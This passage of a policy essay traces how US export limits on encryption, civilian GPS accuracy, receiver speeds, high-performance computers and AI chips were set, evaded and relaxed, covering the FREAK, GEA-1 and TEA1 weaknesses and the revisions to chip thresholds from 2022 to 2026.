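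No one has counted the thefts that the limit made possible. Few people encrypted anything in the mid-1990s, and the National Research Council committee blamed most of the insecurity of computer networks on careless users and badly built products, which longer keys would not have fixed. The best evidence of harm is that millions of people received weaker protection than they could have had for the same price. The exemption the government gave to banks is the best evidence that it understood this.

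### Whether the limit bought the intelligence agencies a decade

Defenders of the policy can answer that the weakness was worth it because the NSA could keep reading foreign communications for another ten years. Diffie, who helped invent public-key encryption, and Landau provide some of the strongest support for this. They opposed the controls but judge that export limits prevented widespread encryption for forty of the fifty years they were in force.

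The National Research Council committee, 13 of whose 16 members had security clearances, also found that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption around the world. More than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, so controls on American software affected much of the market. Very few foreign companies sold word processors or browsers with encryption built in. Separate encryption programs were available abroad, but they were less convenient and often bad. The committee looked at brochures and manuals for some of them and found a British product that accepted a key one character long and an Israeli one with a master password supplied by the manufacturer.

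But the committee thought that the low use of encryption came from some combination of the controls and a general lack of interest in security. Americans could buy strong encryption freely and mostly did not, so foreigners might not have used it even without the controls. The controls also had little effect on the most important intelligence targets. Major powers designed their own ciphers, and the states of most interest to American intelligence were the most likely to copy American software illegally.

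For police the benefit is even less clear. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed 11 people involved in the key escrow dispute. One of them, Dorothy Denning, had advised the FBI and supported Clipper, yet recalled that the bureau "was not having all that much trouble dealing with crypto". Stewart Baker, a former NSA lawyer, argued that the agency's warnings had been right but early, and that criminals and terrorists were only now making real use of very strong encryption. If he is right, most of the harm the policy was meant to prevent came long after it ended.

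A decade is probably too high an estimate for the 40-bit rule itself. It was in force for about four years and the looser limits for another three, and ordinary people had little reason to encrypt before the web began to carry shopping and banking in the mid-1990s. It seems more likely that the rules delayed the use of encryption by ordinary foreign companies and individuals by a few years. The value of that delay depends on which messages the NSA read because of it and what the government did with them, which remains secret. The cleared members of the committee saw some of the classified evidence and did not think it essential to the debate. The committee concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It recommended relaxing the controls step by step without abolishing them, and making products with DES easy to export.

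The NSA found other ways to read encrypted communications. Documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe a programme to break internet encryption, influence technical standards and insert weaknesses into commercial products. A British intelligence document from 2010 dates the effort to "the past decade", so it began at about the time the export limits ended. Jarvis and Martin think that the agency may have increased its spending on covert access because it had lost the public dispute. That would suggest that the limits had been useful to the agency and that it could replace at least part of what it lost.

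### What ended the policy

Industry pressure was probably the main cause. Ten of the eleven people whom Jarvis and Martin interviewed thought that industry had influenced the debate, and several, including Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the Clinton administration's committee on encryption, called it the biggest factor in the end of key escrow. The eleventh, an NSA technical director, gave most weight to court rulings and public concern about privacy. The interviewees were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and only about a fifth of the people approached agreed to take part, but McConnell was well placed to know and had no obvious reason to overstate the companies' influence.

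The evidence for the companies' losses is weaker than the evidence for their influence. The Economic Strategy Institute forecast in 1998 that the controls would cost the American economy $35–96 billion by 2002. That forecast included indirect effects throughout the economy, and the government changed the policy before anyone could check it. Official licence records seem to show small losses. In the first nine months under the Commerce Department, the government approved 1,075 applications worth $3.3 billion and rejected only 20, worth $1.1 million. But those records leave out products that companies had already weakened to qualify and sales for which they never sought a licence. The true loss was somewhere between these figures, and nobody seems to have measured it.

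The companies' argument became more persuasive each year as more encryption products became available abroad. A survey in 1997 found 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries, and another in June 1999 found more than 800 from 35, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. Companies also found lawful ways round the rules. The government treated source code printed in a book as speech but restricted the same code on a disk. Network Associates, which owned the encryption program PGP, therefore let a Swiss company write its own version from a published book, and a Dutch firm sold it. The spread of open-source software, which programmers in many countries write together and anyone can modify, made such limits even harder to enforce. If an American operating system was exported without encryption, foreign programmers could add it.

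The code-breaking demonstrations made particular limits hard to defend. In September 1998, two months after the EFF machine won its contest, Gore announced that companies could export 56-bit products without key recovery. The timing suggests a connection, but the administration had already been negotiating with industry for months. A government that loses confidence in one limit can also choose a higher one, and the administration kept its limits on longer keys for another 16 months. EFF's *Cracking DES* reports that its machine, working with nearly 100,000 PCs, later found another DES key in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

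The courts came close to ending the controls. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program online, arguing that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. He won in a federal district court and again before three judges of the Ninth Circuit appeals court. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but after the government relaxed its rules, the court agreed that there was nothing left to decide. In a similar case, a judge in Washington had ruled for the government. McConnell said that briefings for senior officials on key escrow never mentioned the lawsuits. Diffie and Landau believe that the government feared a defeat in the Supreme Court, so the litigation may have mattered more in 1999 than it had two years earlier.

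The immediate pressure came from Congress, where by 1999 a bill to free most encryption exports had 258 sponsors, a majority of the House. Five committees had approved versions of it, but two of these would have strengthened the president's power over exports, so the outcome was uncertain. The administration announced its own changes that September, avoiding a law that might have taken away its discretion. It also kept some of what the NSA wanted most, since custom-built equipment for national telephone networks still needed approval for sale to foreign governments.

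The government had also begun to consider strengthening the police instead of weakening encryption. It supported a technical centre to help the FBI deal with encrypted evidence. Clinton proposed a bill that would have given the centre $80 million over four years, but no member of Congress introduced it.

### Weak encryption that outlasted the rules

Companies that had built a weak encryption mode for export customers often left it in their products after 2000, because removing it might have prevented connections with older software. Most users never encountered it, since two modern programs normally used a stronger one.

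In March 2015, 15 years after the rules changed, researchers announced a flaw that they named FREAK. An attacker who could interfere with a connection to a website could force the connection into the old export mode, with its 512-bit public keys. The government had set that limit in 1992, and by 2015 such keys could be broken within hours. Kehl and colleagues quote a rough press estimate that the flaw affected connections to "hundreds of thousands or millions of websites". Two months later another team announced Logjam, which exploited export-grade keys in a different method of agreeing on a key. The people at risk from both flaws included Americans, whom the export rules had never been meant to restrict.

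Software makers could remove the old modes with an update. Ciphers built into phones and radios are harder to replace, and two European ones were weaker than their stated key lengths. GEA-1, a cipher from the late 1990s for data on early mobile networks, has a 64-bit key. In 2021 Christof Beierle and other cryptographers showed in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* that GEA-1's design reduced the protection to 40 bits. At the EFF machine's speed, a 40-bit search would take 12 seconds, compared with 6.3 years for 64 bits. They considered it very unlikely that the weakness was accidental. Phones still supported the cipher years after the standards had prohibited it.

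TEA1 is one of the ciphers for TETRA, a radio system that police, emergency services, and power grid and railway operators use in many countries. In 2023 the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue reported that TEA1 reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, which the 1998 machine would have tried in a twentieth of a second. ETSI, the European standards body responsible for both ciphers, rejected the description of TEA1 as a backdoor and said that export rules had determined its strength.

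These hidden reductions were in one way worse than the American rule. Anyone could look up that an exported browser used 40 bits and decide not to trust it with a secret, but the designers of GEA-1 and TEA1 kept the ciphers confidential, so a railway that bought radios with an 80-bit key could not know that the effective key was only 32 bits. An extra layer of encryption can compensate for a weak radio cipher, but in 2025 Midnight Blue reported that one such product for TETRA radios reduced a 128-bit key to 56 bits, the length that the EFF machine had defeated in 1998.

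## Degraded civilian GPS

In May 2000, four months after it freed most exports of strong encryption, the US government lifted a limit on another dual-use technology, the Global Positioning System (GPS). For most of the 1990s, the Air Force had deliberately made its public signal less accurate, using a feature called Selective Availability. Civilian receivers could be wrong by about 100 metres, while the US military and its allies had a signal accurate to about 21 metres. The Defense Department wanted to keep enemies from using GPS to aim weapons, so the defenders in this case were mainly US and allied forces.

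The Air Force could enforce the limit with almost no effort. It controlled all 24 satellites that every GPS receiver in the world relied on, so it didn't need to inspect factories or license exports. Despite this control, users could get round the limit within a few years, partly with help from other branches of the US government.

### How a receiver finds its position

*The Global Positioning System* (1995), a joint review by the National Academy of Public Administration and the National Research Council that Congress ordered, explains how a GPS receiver finds its position. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time it sent the signal. The receiver subtracts that time from the time of arrival and multiplies the difference by the speed of light, about 300 metres per millionth of a second, to get its distance from the satellite. That distance places the receiver somewhere on a sphere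 around the satellite. Three such spheres meet at two points, usually only one of which is near the ground.

In practice the receiver needs a fourth satellite, because its own clock is much worse than the atomic clocks in orbit. A clock that is wrong by a thousandth of a second would put every distance out by 300 km. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as one more unknown. For each satellite *i*,

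$$\sqrt{(x-x_i)^2+(y-y_i)^2+(z-z_i)^2} = c\,(t_i - s_i - b)$$

Here *xᵢ*, *yᵢ* and *zᵢ* give the satellite's position, *sᵢ* is the time it sent the signal, *tᵢ* is the time the signal arrived by the receiver's clock, *b* is how far that clock is ahead, and *c* is the speed of light. Four satellites give four equations, enough to find *b* and the receiver's position *x*, *y*, *z*.

### What Selective Availability did

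The Air Force falsified the satellites' data. It varied their clocks, which made *sᵢ* wrong, and could put errors into the orbital data, which made *xᵢ*, *yᵢ* and *zᵢ* wrong. A clock error of a third of a microsecond shifts the measured distance by 100 metres. The error kept changing, so a user who stood still could not quickly average it away. Military receivers held secret keys that let them remove it.

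According to *GPS SA Event Talking Points*, a government briefing note, the Air Force began degrading the civilian signal in March 1990, set the degradation to zero that September for the war against Iraq, and restored it in July 1991. The government suspended it because American forces, whom it was meant to protect, did not have enough military receivers, and many would have had to rely on the degraded signal.

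Official GPS accuracy figures give the distance from the true position within which 95% of a receiver's readings should fall. *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*, a government web page, puts this distance at 100 metres with Selective Availability on and 20 metres with it off. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* reports better results from a station in Kentucky, where 95% of positions fell within 45.0 metres on 1 May 2000, with the feature on, and within 6.3 metres on 3 May, with it off. That station had an expensive receiver that corrected for delays in the upper atmosphere, so an ordinary user would have done somewhat worse.

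### Differential correction

A user can cancel most of the error with corrections from a second receiver at a known position. Suppose a station on the coast, at a precisely surveyed position, uses a satellite's broadcast position to calculate that the satellite is 20,500,000 metres away, but the signal's timing gives 20,500,072 metres. The station broadcasts a correction of −72 metres for that satellite. A fishing boat nearby measures its own distance from the satellite as 20,507,074 metres, applies the correction and gets 20,507,002. If the true distance is 20,507,000, the remaining error is 2 metres, perhaps from noise in the boat's receiver. The boat does the same for the other satellites and then calculates its position.

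The correction works whatever caused the 72-metre error. If Selective Availability caused 65 metres of it and the atmosphere caused 7, the correction removes both. With neither Selective Availability nor a correction, the boat's distance would have been wrong by 9 metres. A user with a degraded signal and a correction could therefore get more accurate results than a user with the full signal and no correction.

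The method has limits. Errors in the satellite's orbital data look slightly different from different places, so a single station's corrections get worse with distance. Corrections also go out of date. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), the fuller technical study behind the joint review, calculated how long a correction would last without Selective Availability if satellite clocks drift by 5 parts in 10 trillion and users can tolerate an extra 0.2 metres of error:

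$$t = \frac{0.2}{(3 \times 10^8)(5 \times 10^{-13})} \approx 1{,}333 \text{ seconds}$$

That is about 22 minutes. With the feature on, the station had to track an error that the Air Force was deliberately changing. If that error shifted by 20 centimetres a second, a correction would last one second.

### Civil agencies that undid the military's limit

By 1995 the US Coast Guard was broadcasting GPS corrections that let boats fix their positions to better than 100 metres. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was planning a network of 24 reference stations that would send corrections to aircraft by satellite. Together with a system planned by the Army Corps of Engineers, these systems would cover the whole United States and beyond. The National Research Council found that commercial and government services already gave accuracies approaching one metre in most of the world's populated areas.

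The government was paying one set of agencies to remove an error that another was adding. In 2000 the Transportation Department was spending $100–120 million a year on correction systems. Some of that spending was needed anyway, because pilots landing in poor visibility need accuracy of a metre or less, which GPS could not provide even without the deliberate error. But Selective Availability made the FAA's system more expensive and complicated, because the frequent corrections it required took up capacity that could have carried safety warnings.

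The limit mainly affected people who did not want to buy extra equipment. Fishermen could use Loran-C, an older radio navigation system, to return to within 20 to 30 metres of a good spot, so the National Research Council expected many recreational boaters to see little reason to switch to GPS. Car navigation needed accuracy of 5 to 20 metres.

### The argument in 1995

The Defense Department had a reasonable case for keeping the limit. It thought an enemy would probably use the public signal without corrections, because correcting it took more effort and skill. If an enemy relied on a correction station, American forces could find and destroy it or jam its broadcasts.

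The National Research Council committee replied that anyone able to build a GPS-guided weapon could also set up a station to broadcast corrections. Such a station was small and cheap, took less than an hour to set up, and could transmit in short bursts at low power to make it hard to find. Russia was also completing its own satellite system, GLONASS, whose public signal was about as accurate as GPS without the added error. And accuracy of 100 metres was enough for an enemy who wanted to terrorise a city with chemical or explosive weapons. The committee concluded that American forces would need to jam the public signal in a war whether it was accurate to 30 metres or 100. It recommended setting the error to zero immediately and keeping the option of restoring it for three years.

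Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995) were more cautious in *The Global Positioning System*, a review by the research organisation RAND. They found that GPS guidance could make missiles such as the Scud 20–25% more accurate overall, but that the degraded signal already provided most of this gain. They worried more about cruise missiles, which could use GPS to hit large fixed targets. They also noted the argument that the limit would be politically hard to restore once civilians depended on full accuracy. They recommended keeping the limit until the military had demonstrated other ways to stop enemies from using GPS, although they accepted that the spread of corrections was already undermining the case for it.

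The committee was more convincing about how little the limit achieved, since correction services were already running. Pace and colleagues had the better argument about timing, because the committee itself found the military's existing countermeasures inadequate, and even a weak limit may be worth keeping for a few years if the alternative isn't ready.

The reviews also disagreed about the economic benefit of removing the error. The committee expected it to bring many more people to GPS, while Pace and colleagues thought falling prices mattered more. Sales were already doubling every two or three years by 2000, so their later growth does not show which review was right.

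### Conditions for ending the limit

The U.S. Congress tried to force a decision on Selective Availability. Its *Defense Authorization Conference Report* barred the Defense Department from using it after 1 May 1996 unless the department submitted a plan, with dates, for developing both a way to deny GPS to hostile forces without hindering civilians or its own troops and receivers that were much harder to jam.

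In March 1996 President Clinton announced that the limit would end within a decade. The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) promised the armed forces enough time and money to prepare, and required the president to decide each year from 2000 whether to keep the limit.

The US government stopped degrading civilian GPS six years early. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Neal Lane* (2000), Arthur Money, the Defense Department official responsible, said the government had been waiting for proof that it could deny GPS to an adversary in a chosen area. The last convincing test took place shortly before a military working group reported in February 2000. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) cited threat assessments that the change would have "minimal impact on national security". He also gave civilian reasons,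 such as helping an ambulance crew tell which side of a motorway to go to.

Officials had another motive, which they played down in public. A declassified memo to Clinton of 28 April 2000 (Clinton Presidential Library, 2026) says the decision might influence Europeans who were considering their own satellite system: "We hope to discourage Galileo's development." Three days later, an official told reporters that foreign systems were "not really a driver". Europe built Galileo anyway. The memo does support the main point of the public account, quoting the defence secretary's judgement that the feature had "minimal military utility".

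### Regional denial and its costs

The United States replaced the cap on civilian accuracy with two defences, a way to block the public signal in a war zone and military equipment that could work without it. GPS satellites broadcast on two frequencies. The public signal used only one, while an encrypted military signal used both, so American forces could jam the public frequency and navigate with the other. Jamming could also block correction broadcasts and GLONASS, neither of which Selective Availability had affected.

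In 1995, most military receivers needed the public signal to find the encrypted one, so if American forces jammed the public signal, they could leave their own troops without GPS. The National Research Council recommended receivers that could pick up the military signal directly. It also recommended keeping the encryption, known as Anti-Spoofing, because encryption makes it harder for an enemy to fool a military receiver with a counterfeit signal. The armed forces would then have the advantage of a more secure signal and would no longer need to degrade the civilian one.

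Money said that if the military denied GPS in the Balkans, users in Berlin or Athens would not have a problem. Users inside the area would be much worse off than before, because Selective Availability gave them a position about 100 metres out, while jamming can leave them with no position at all. Spoofing can be worse, since the receiver shows a false position and the user may not notice.

Recent interference by other countries suggests how much regional denial could harm civilians. In 2024 Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, an Estonian city outside any war zone, for a month because GPS interference had prevented aircraft from landing there. Estonia blamed Russia for the interference. More people now depend on GPS than in 2000, and in a policy on such services, the White House (2021) called them "essential but largely invisible" parts of the world's economic infrastructure. Regional denial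 is still a better trade-off than degrading the signal for everyone all the time, but the harm to civilians stays small only if commanders use it rarely and can keep it within a small area.

### Removing the feature from new satellites

Clinton's order of 2000 set the error to zero but told the Defense Department to keep the ability to restore it. The government did not restore the error after the attacks of September 2001 or during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. *Special Notices Regarding GPS Selective Availability* records that the government reassured civilians that they would keep full accuracy.

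The Air Force nevertheless planned to include selective availability (SA), the feature that degrades the civilian signal, in its next generation of satellites, GPS III. A federal advisory board objected that this bred mistrust abroad, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ditch Selective Degradation*. Its chairman was James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary who had led one of the two panels behind the joint review of 1995. Government Executive's *Pentagon urged not to use ability to degrade GPS signals* (2007) quotes him as unable to "conceive any scenario in which SA has any credibility today". In September 2007 the government decided to buy the new satellites without SA, which made its promise not to degrade the signal more believable because the new equipment would be unable to do so.

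### Speed and altitude limits on receivers

A narrower cap survived, on receivers instead of satellites. An older version of the US Munitions List, the list of goods that need an arms-export licence, covered any GPS receiver designed to work above 60,000 feet (about 18 km) and at 1,000 knots (about 514 metres per second) or more, according to Deltek's *US Munitions List Category XV*.

The terms have since changed. In 2016 the State Department moved military receivers to another part of the list, and the Office of Space Commerce's *ITAR Controls on GPS/GNSS Receivers Updated* (2016) notes that the vast majority of civilian receivers fall under the Commerce Department's more lenient rules. By March 2022, according to Kim's *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment* (2022), the main performance limit for civilian receivers was a speed of 600 metres per second, with no altitude condition, and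 it applied only to receivers designed or modified for airborne use. The figure comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among 35 countries that include most suppliers of advanced missiles. Because so many countries take part, controlled receivers are less available from foreign sources, which an American rule alone could not achieve.

Legally, this limit is a trigger threshold, because a company may export a receiver that works at higher speeds if it gets a licence. A manufacturer can avoid needing a licence by programming the receiver to stop giving positions above the limit, which then acts as a cap for the buyer. This barely affects ordinary users, since an airliner flies at about 250 metres per second, and cars, phones and consumer drones that use satellite positioning are slower still. It does affect companies that build rockets and satellites, and receivers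 for use in space have their own export category.

There seems to be no published study of whether the limit has slowed any missile programme. It probably makes it harder to use a shop-bought receiver in a ballistic missile, which soon exceeds 600 metres per second. But a country that can build such a missile may well be able to build or reprogram a receiver, and Pace and colleagues calculated only a modest gain in accuracy from using one. They worried more about cruise missiles, many of which fly no faster than an airliner and so stay below the limit. The rules also cover receivers designed for missiles, whatever their speed, but cannot easily stop someone from fitting an ordinary receiver to a missile. The limit's benefit may therefore be small, though it burdens almost no one.

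## Speed thresholds for exported computers and AI chips

The speed limit on exported GPS receivers could stay roughly the same for decades because airliners and cars did not get much faster, but computers did. In 1992 the US government required a licence to export any computer that could perform more than 195 million operations per second. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop could perform 6,000 to 12,000 million, so the government had to keep raising the limit to avoid requiring licences for office computers. Since 2022 it has limited exports of AI chips in a similar way, and it has revised that limit several times, partly because a manufacturer designed chips to fall just below it.

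### Why governments controlled fast computers

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use fast computers to design weapons, break codes and manage battles. The main worry was nuclear weapons. As McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a simulated nuclear explosion relies on data from real tests, which few countries have, so a fast computer is of limited use to a country that has never tested a bomb. China and Russia have tested many, and could use simulations to improve their warheads with fewer tests, or without any that other countries might detect.

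Many weapons took little computing power to design. Engineers designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules, and the F-22 fighter with a Cray supercomputer that was slower, by the official measure, than a single Pentium III chip of 1999. A White House report that year concluded that computers of any speed could have significant military uses. Any limit low enough to prevent such uses would have covered home computers.

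### How the MTOPS rating worked

Officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The calculation started with *R*, the rate at which a processor could in principle perform operations, and adjusted it for *w*, the length in bits of the numbers it worked on:

$$\text{rating} = R \times \left(\frac{1}{3} + \frac{w}{96}\right)$$

An operation on 64-bit numbers counted in full, and one on 32-bit numbers counted as two-thirds. Exporters then added up the speeds of the machine's processors, giving less weight to each one after the first.

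In *Export Controls* (1999), GAO, which audits government agencies for Congress, lists manufacturers' estimates of MTOPS ratings for chips of the time. A 550 MHz Pentium III Xeon scored 1,283 MTOPS, and each additional one in the same machine added 1,100, so a machine with eight scored 8,983. An exporter could calculate the rating from the machine's specifications without running a test. But the Pentium III chips on the list all scored about 2.33 times their clock speed in megahertz, so their ratings gave almost no information beyond clock speed. The rating also ignored how quickly a machine could fetch data from memory.

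### The limit and the market

For most countries the limit was a trigger threshold, like the one on GPS receivers. From 1996 the threshold depended on the buyer's country. Sales to Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while sales to countries such as Iran and Iraq were essentially prohibited. About 50 countries in between, including China, Russia, India and Israel, faced the limits below, which come from GAO and McLoughlin and Fergusson.

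| Date | A sale to China or Russia needed a licence above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones from early 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |
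| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure |

Between 1992 and 2002 the limit rose 974-fold, which means that it doubled about once a year:

$$\frac{120 \text{ months}}{\log_2(190{,}000/195)} \approx 12 \text{ months}$$

Processors improved more slowly. Intel's 386 chip of 1985 scored about 6 MTOPS and its fastest Pentium III of October 1999 scored 1,710, so performance doubled about every 21 months.

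The limit rose faster than chip speeds because officials matched it to machines with more and more processors. The two limits announced in July 1999, 6,500 and 12,300 MTOPS, were just above the expected ratings of Intel-based computers with four processors (6,250) and eight processors (12,251). The 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS matched a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. It was 15 times the 12,300 limit, with faster chips accounting for a factor of 3.9 and the move from eight processors to 32 for a factor of 4.

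The rules still lagged behind the technology. In 1997 Congress required exporters to notify the government of sales above a lower level, and any increase in that level could take effect only six months after the president had justified it. If chip speeds double every 21 months, they rise 22% in six months. Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in October 2000, and because of the two different waiting periods, two increases then took effect only 22 days apart. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006), the notification level rose to 28,000 MTOPS on 26 February 2001 and to 85,000 on 20 March.

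Some experts proposed adjusting the limit automatically. The government could set it at a fixed multiple of the speed of the newest mass-produced chip, or at the speed of the slowest machine on a published list of the world's 500 fastest. Either method would have avoided repeated revisions, but the limit would rise with the market even if the newly permitted machines were dangerous. A US official made this objection to the chip-based method.

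### Clusters of ordinary computers

Buyers can get round a limit on each machine by joining smaller machines into a cluster, a network of ordinary computers with software that divides a calculation among them. Twenty-two computers with one 550 MHz Xeon chip each together exceed the August 2000 limit of 28,000 MTOPS, although each has less than a twentieth of that.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that by May 1999 people had built computer clusters with speeds of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts on general sale. A research centre in India, one of the restricted countries, also had one. GAO concluded that controlling individual machines was "ineffective". It cited an analysis by Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, which found that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

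But clusters suit some calculations better than others. A search for an encryption key can be divided into parts that run separately, which is why nearly 100,000 PCs could help to find a DES key. In a simulated explosion, each small region affects its neighbours, so the processors must exchange results at every step. Suppose a step takes one processor 100 milliseconds. A hundred processors can do the arithmetic in one millisecond, but if exchanging the results over a network takes another nine, the cluster is only 10 times as fast as one processor. A 100-processor supercomputer that exchanged the results in a tenth of a millisecond would be about 91 times as fast.

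Clusters were also hard to run. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster did not match a single high-performance computer. In *Export Controls* (2002), GAO therefore objected that the 190,000 limit would let countries buy machines they had found difficult to build. This seems to conflict with GAO's view in 2000 that the control was ineffective. Both views can be right if the control no longer kept raw speed from other countries but still made tightly connected machines harder to get.

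Single large machines were also easier to trace. Russia reportedly evaded the licensing rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons centre, and agreed after two years of negotiation to move them to a commercial one. A Sun computer that had reached a Chinese military research institute without a licence went back to the United States in 1997. A roomful of PCs bought from different shops would have been much harder to recover. Even for large machines, American inspectors had a backlog of about 700 checks in January 2002, and China had refused them access to some advanced computers.

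### The new measure of 2006

By 2006 MTOPS no longer separated the machines that worried officials from ordinary ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that cheap chips had gained extra multimedia instructions, which work on short numbers. Counting these could overstate a machine's capacity for scientific work by up to a factor of two. The MTOPS formula also arguably underrated vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and are especially useful for national security work.

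The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more:

$$\text{APP} = \sum_i W_i R_i$$

Here *Rᵢ* is the peak speed of processor *i* in trillions of operations per second (teraflops), and the weight *Wᵢ* is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The United States and its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate export controls, set the limit at 0.75. A computer with only vector processors reached the limit at about 0.83 teraflops, and one with no vector processors reached it at 2.5.

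This was a better proxy, because it gave more weight to the machines most useful to weapons designers. But anyone could still cluster machines that were each below the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the 0.75 level took account of Chinese clusters already on the list of the 500 fastest computers, so officials were again setting the limit according to what they could still control.

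### What the auditors criticised

The law required the president to justify each increase to Congress by addressing whether foreign sellers offered such computers, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO repeatedly found the justifications inadequate. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) had already concluded that the study behind the 1996 increase lacked evidence that the spread of fast computers could not be controlled. In August 2000 the White House described 22 military uses of computers up to the new limit, although a government-sponsored study listed 172.

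The 2002 increase had the weakest support. The White House named ten companies that would soon be selling 32-processor Itanium servers. GAO contacted them that spring and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a machine. The Commerce Department had not formally tested foreign availability itself. Officials said this was because the industry had made its case informally.

GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that Commerce had licensed 29 computers with extensive conditions since 2002, and that all but one would now be exempt from licensing. The Defense Department replied that military uses were too numerous and changed too quickly for it to analyse them all, and that computers were obsolete within three to six years. GAO answered that a computer too old for the US government could still help another country's military. The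 Defense Department was probably right that a complete list of military uses was impractical, but it could have examined the 29 computers licensed with extensive conditions.

The controls seem to have cost American companies little by then. US exports of computers and components to China came to $780 million in 2004, about 3% of all such US exports, and licence applications for China covered only $35 million of equipment, technology and software in fiscal year 2004. These figures exclude any sales companies did not attempt because of the rules.

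### Denying technology or staying ahead

In 2000 GAO recommended that the Defense Department work out what countermeasures it needed against countries that obtained fast computers. The Commerce Department replied that the best countermeasure was to keep the American military supplied with the latest computer technology.

The Defense Science Board (1999), which advises the defence secretary, had taken a similar view in a report on globalisation. It called the spread of technology across borders "largely irresistible" and said that the Pentagon needed "a new approach to maintaining military dominance". Because commercial companies now developed much of the technology in modern weapons, the board expected America's advantage to depend less on components than on skill in combining them. It also warned that the Pentagon's production budget had fallen by more than 70% in a decade, which had eliminated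 much of the defence industry's own research spending.

The board therefore favoured staying ahead over relying on denial, but it still supported protection. It wanted a permanent group to identify essential military capabilities and ways to preserve them, and it wanted aggressive action to secure critical software. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the board also thought clustering weakened restrictions on fast computing, even if governments could control single large machines.

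### AI chips designed to fit the rules

In October 2022 BIS set a speed threshold for the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and if its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processed, was at least 4,800. The data-exchange condition directly addressed clustering, because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results.

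Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for this work, met both conditions. It performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, giving 312 × 16 = 4,992, and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, essentially the same chip with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It later made a similar version of the newer H100, called the H800, which was about three times as fast as the A100 at 16-bit arithmetic but needed no licence because its connections were slower.

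In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on connections. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its processing performance was at least 4,800, or if it was at least 1,600 and the chip also had a high performance density:

$$\text{performance density} = \frac{\text{processing performance}}{\text{chip area in mm}^2} \geq 5.92$$

The density rule stops manufacturers from avoiding the limit by splitting one big chip into several small ones. An H100 scores about 15,800 and has an area of 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19. A quarter of that chip would score about 3,950, below the main threshold, but would have the same density.

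Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368, just below another threshold in the new rules at 2,400, above which even chips of moderate density faced restrictions. The H20 had only about 15% of the H100's processing performance, so it was much less useful for training models than for running them. But its memory was faster than the H100's, and memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can generate text with a trained model. A manufacturer that knows the exact threshold can stay below it by cutting the capabilities its customers need least.

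### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have sorted countries into three groups for chip exports, much like the computer tiers of 1996. The Trump administration began to require a licence for the H20 in April and abandoned the Biden rule in May. In August it agreed to grant H20 licences in return for 15% of the revenue. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export certain more powerful chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, and began to consider them case by case. To qualify for this review, a chip needed a processing performance below 21,000, a limit more than four times the threshold of 2022.

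A limit on shipments to China also does little if a Chinese company can rent the same chips in another country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that addresses this, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies that are based, or have parent companies, in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will divert the chips. Qualifying American-owned customers in those five countries are exempt.

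The November rule uses the location of the customer's headquarters, as well as the chip's speed, as a proxy for danger. Officials told GAO in 2000 that even remote monitoring of a computer could not reveal the purpose of a calculation. A data centre can more easily check who owns a customer, but the customer may hide its ownership behind other companies, and the rule is too new for anyone to know how often that will happen.

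### Whether the chip controls have held China back

Some of the best evidence that the controls matter comes from the companies they restrict. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chinese factories could not quickly make enough chips to replace the banned ones. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year, while Nvidia was selling millions.

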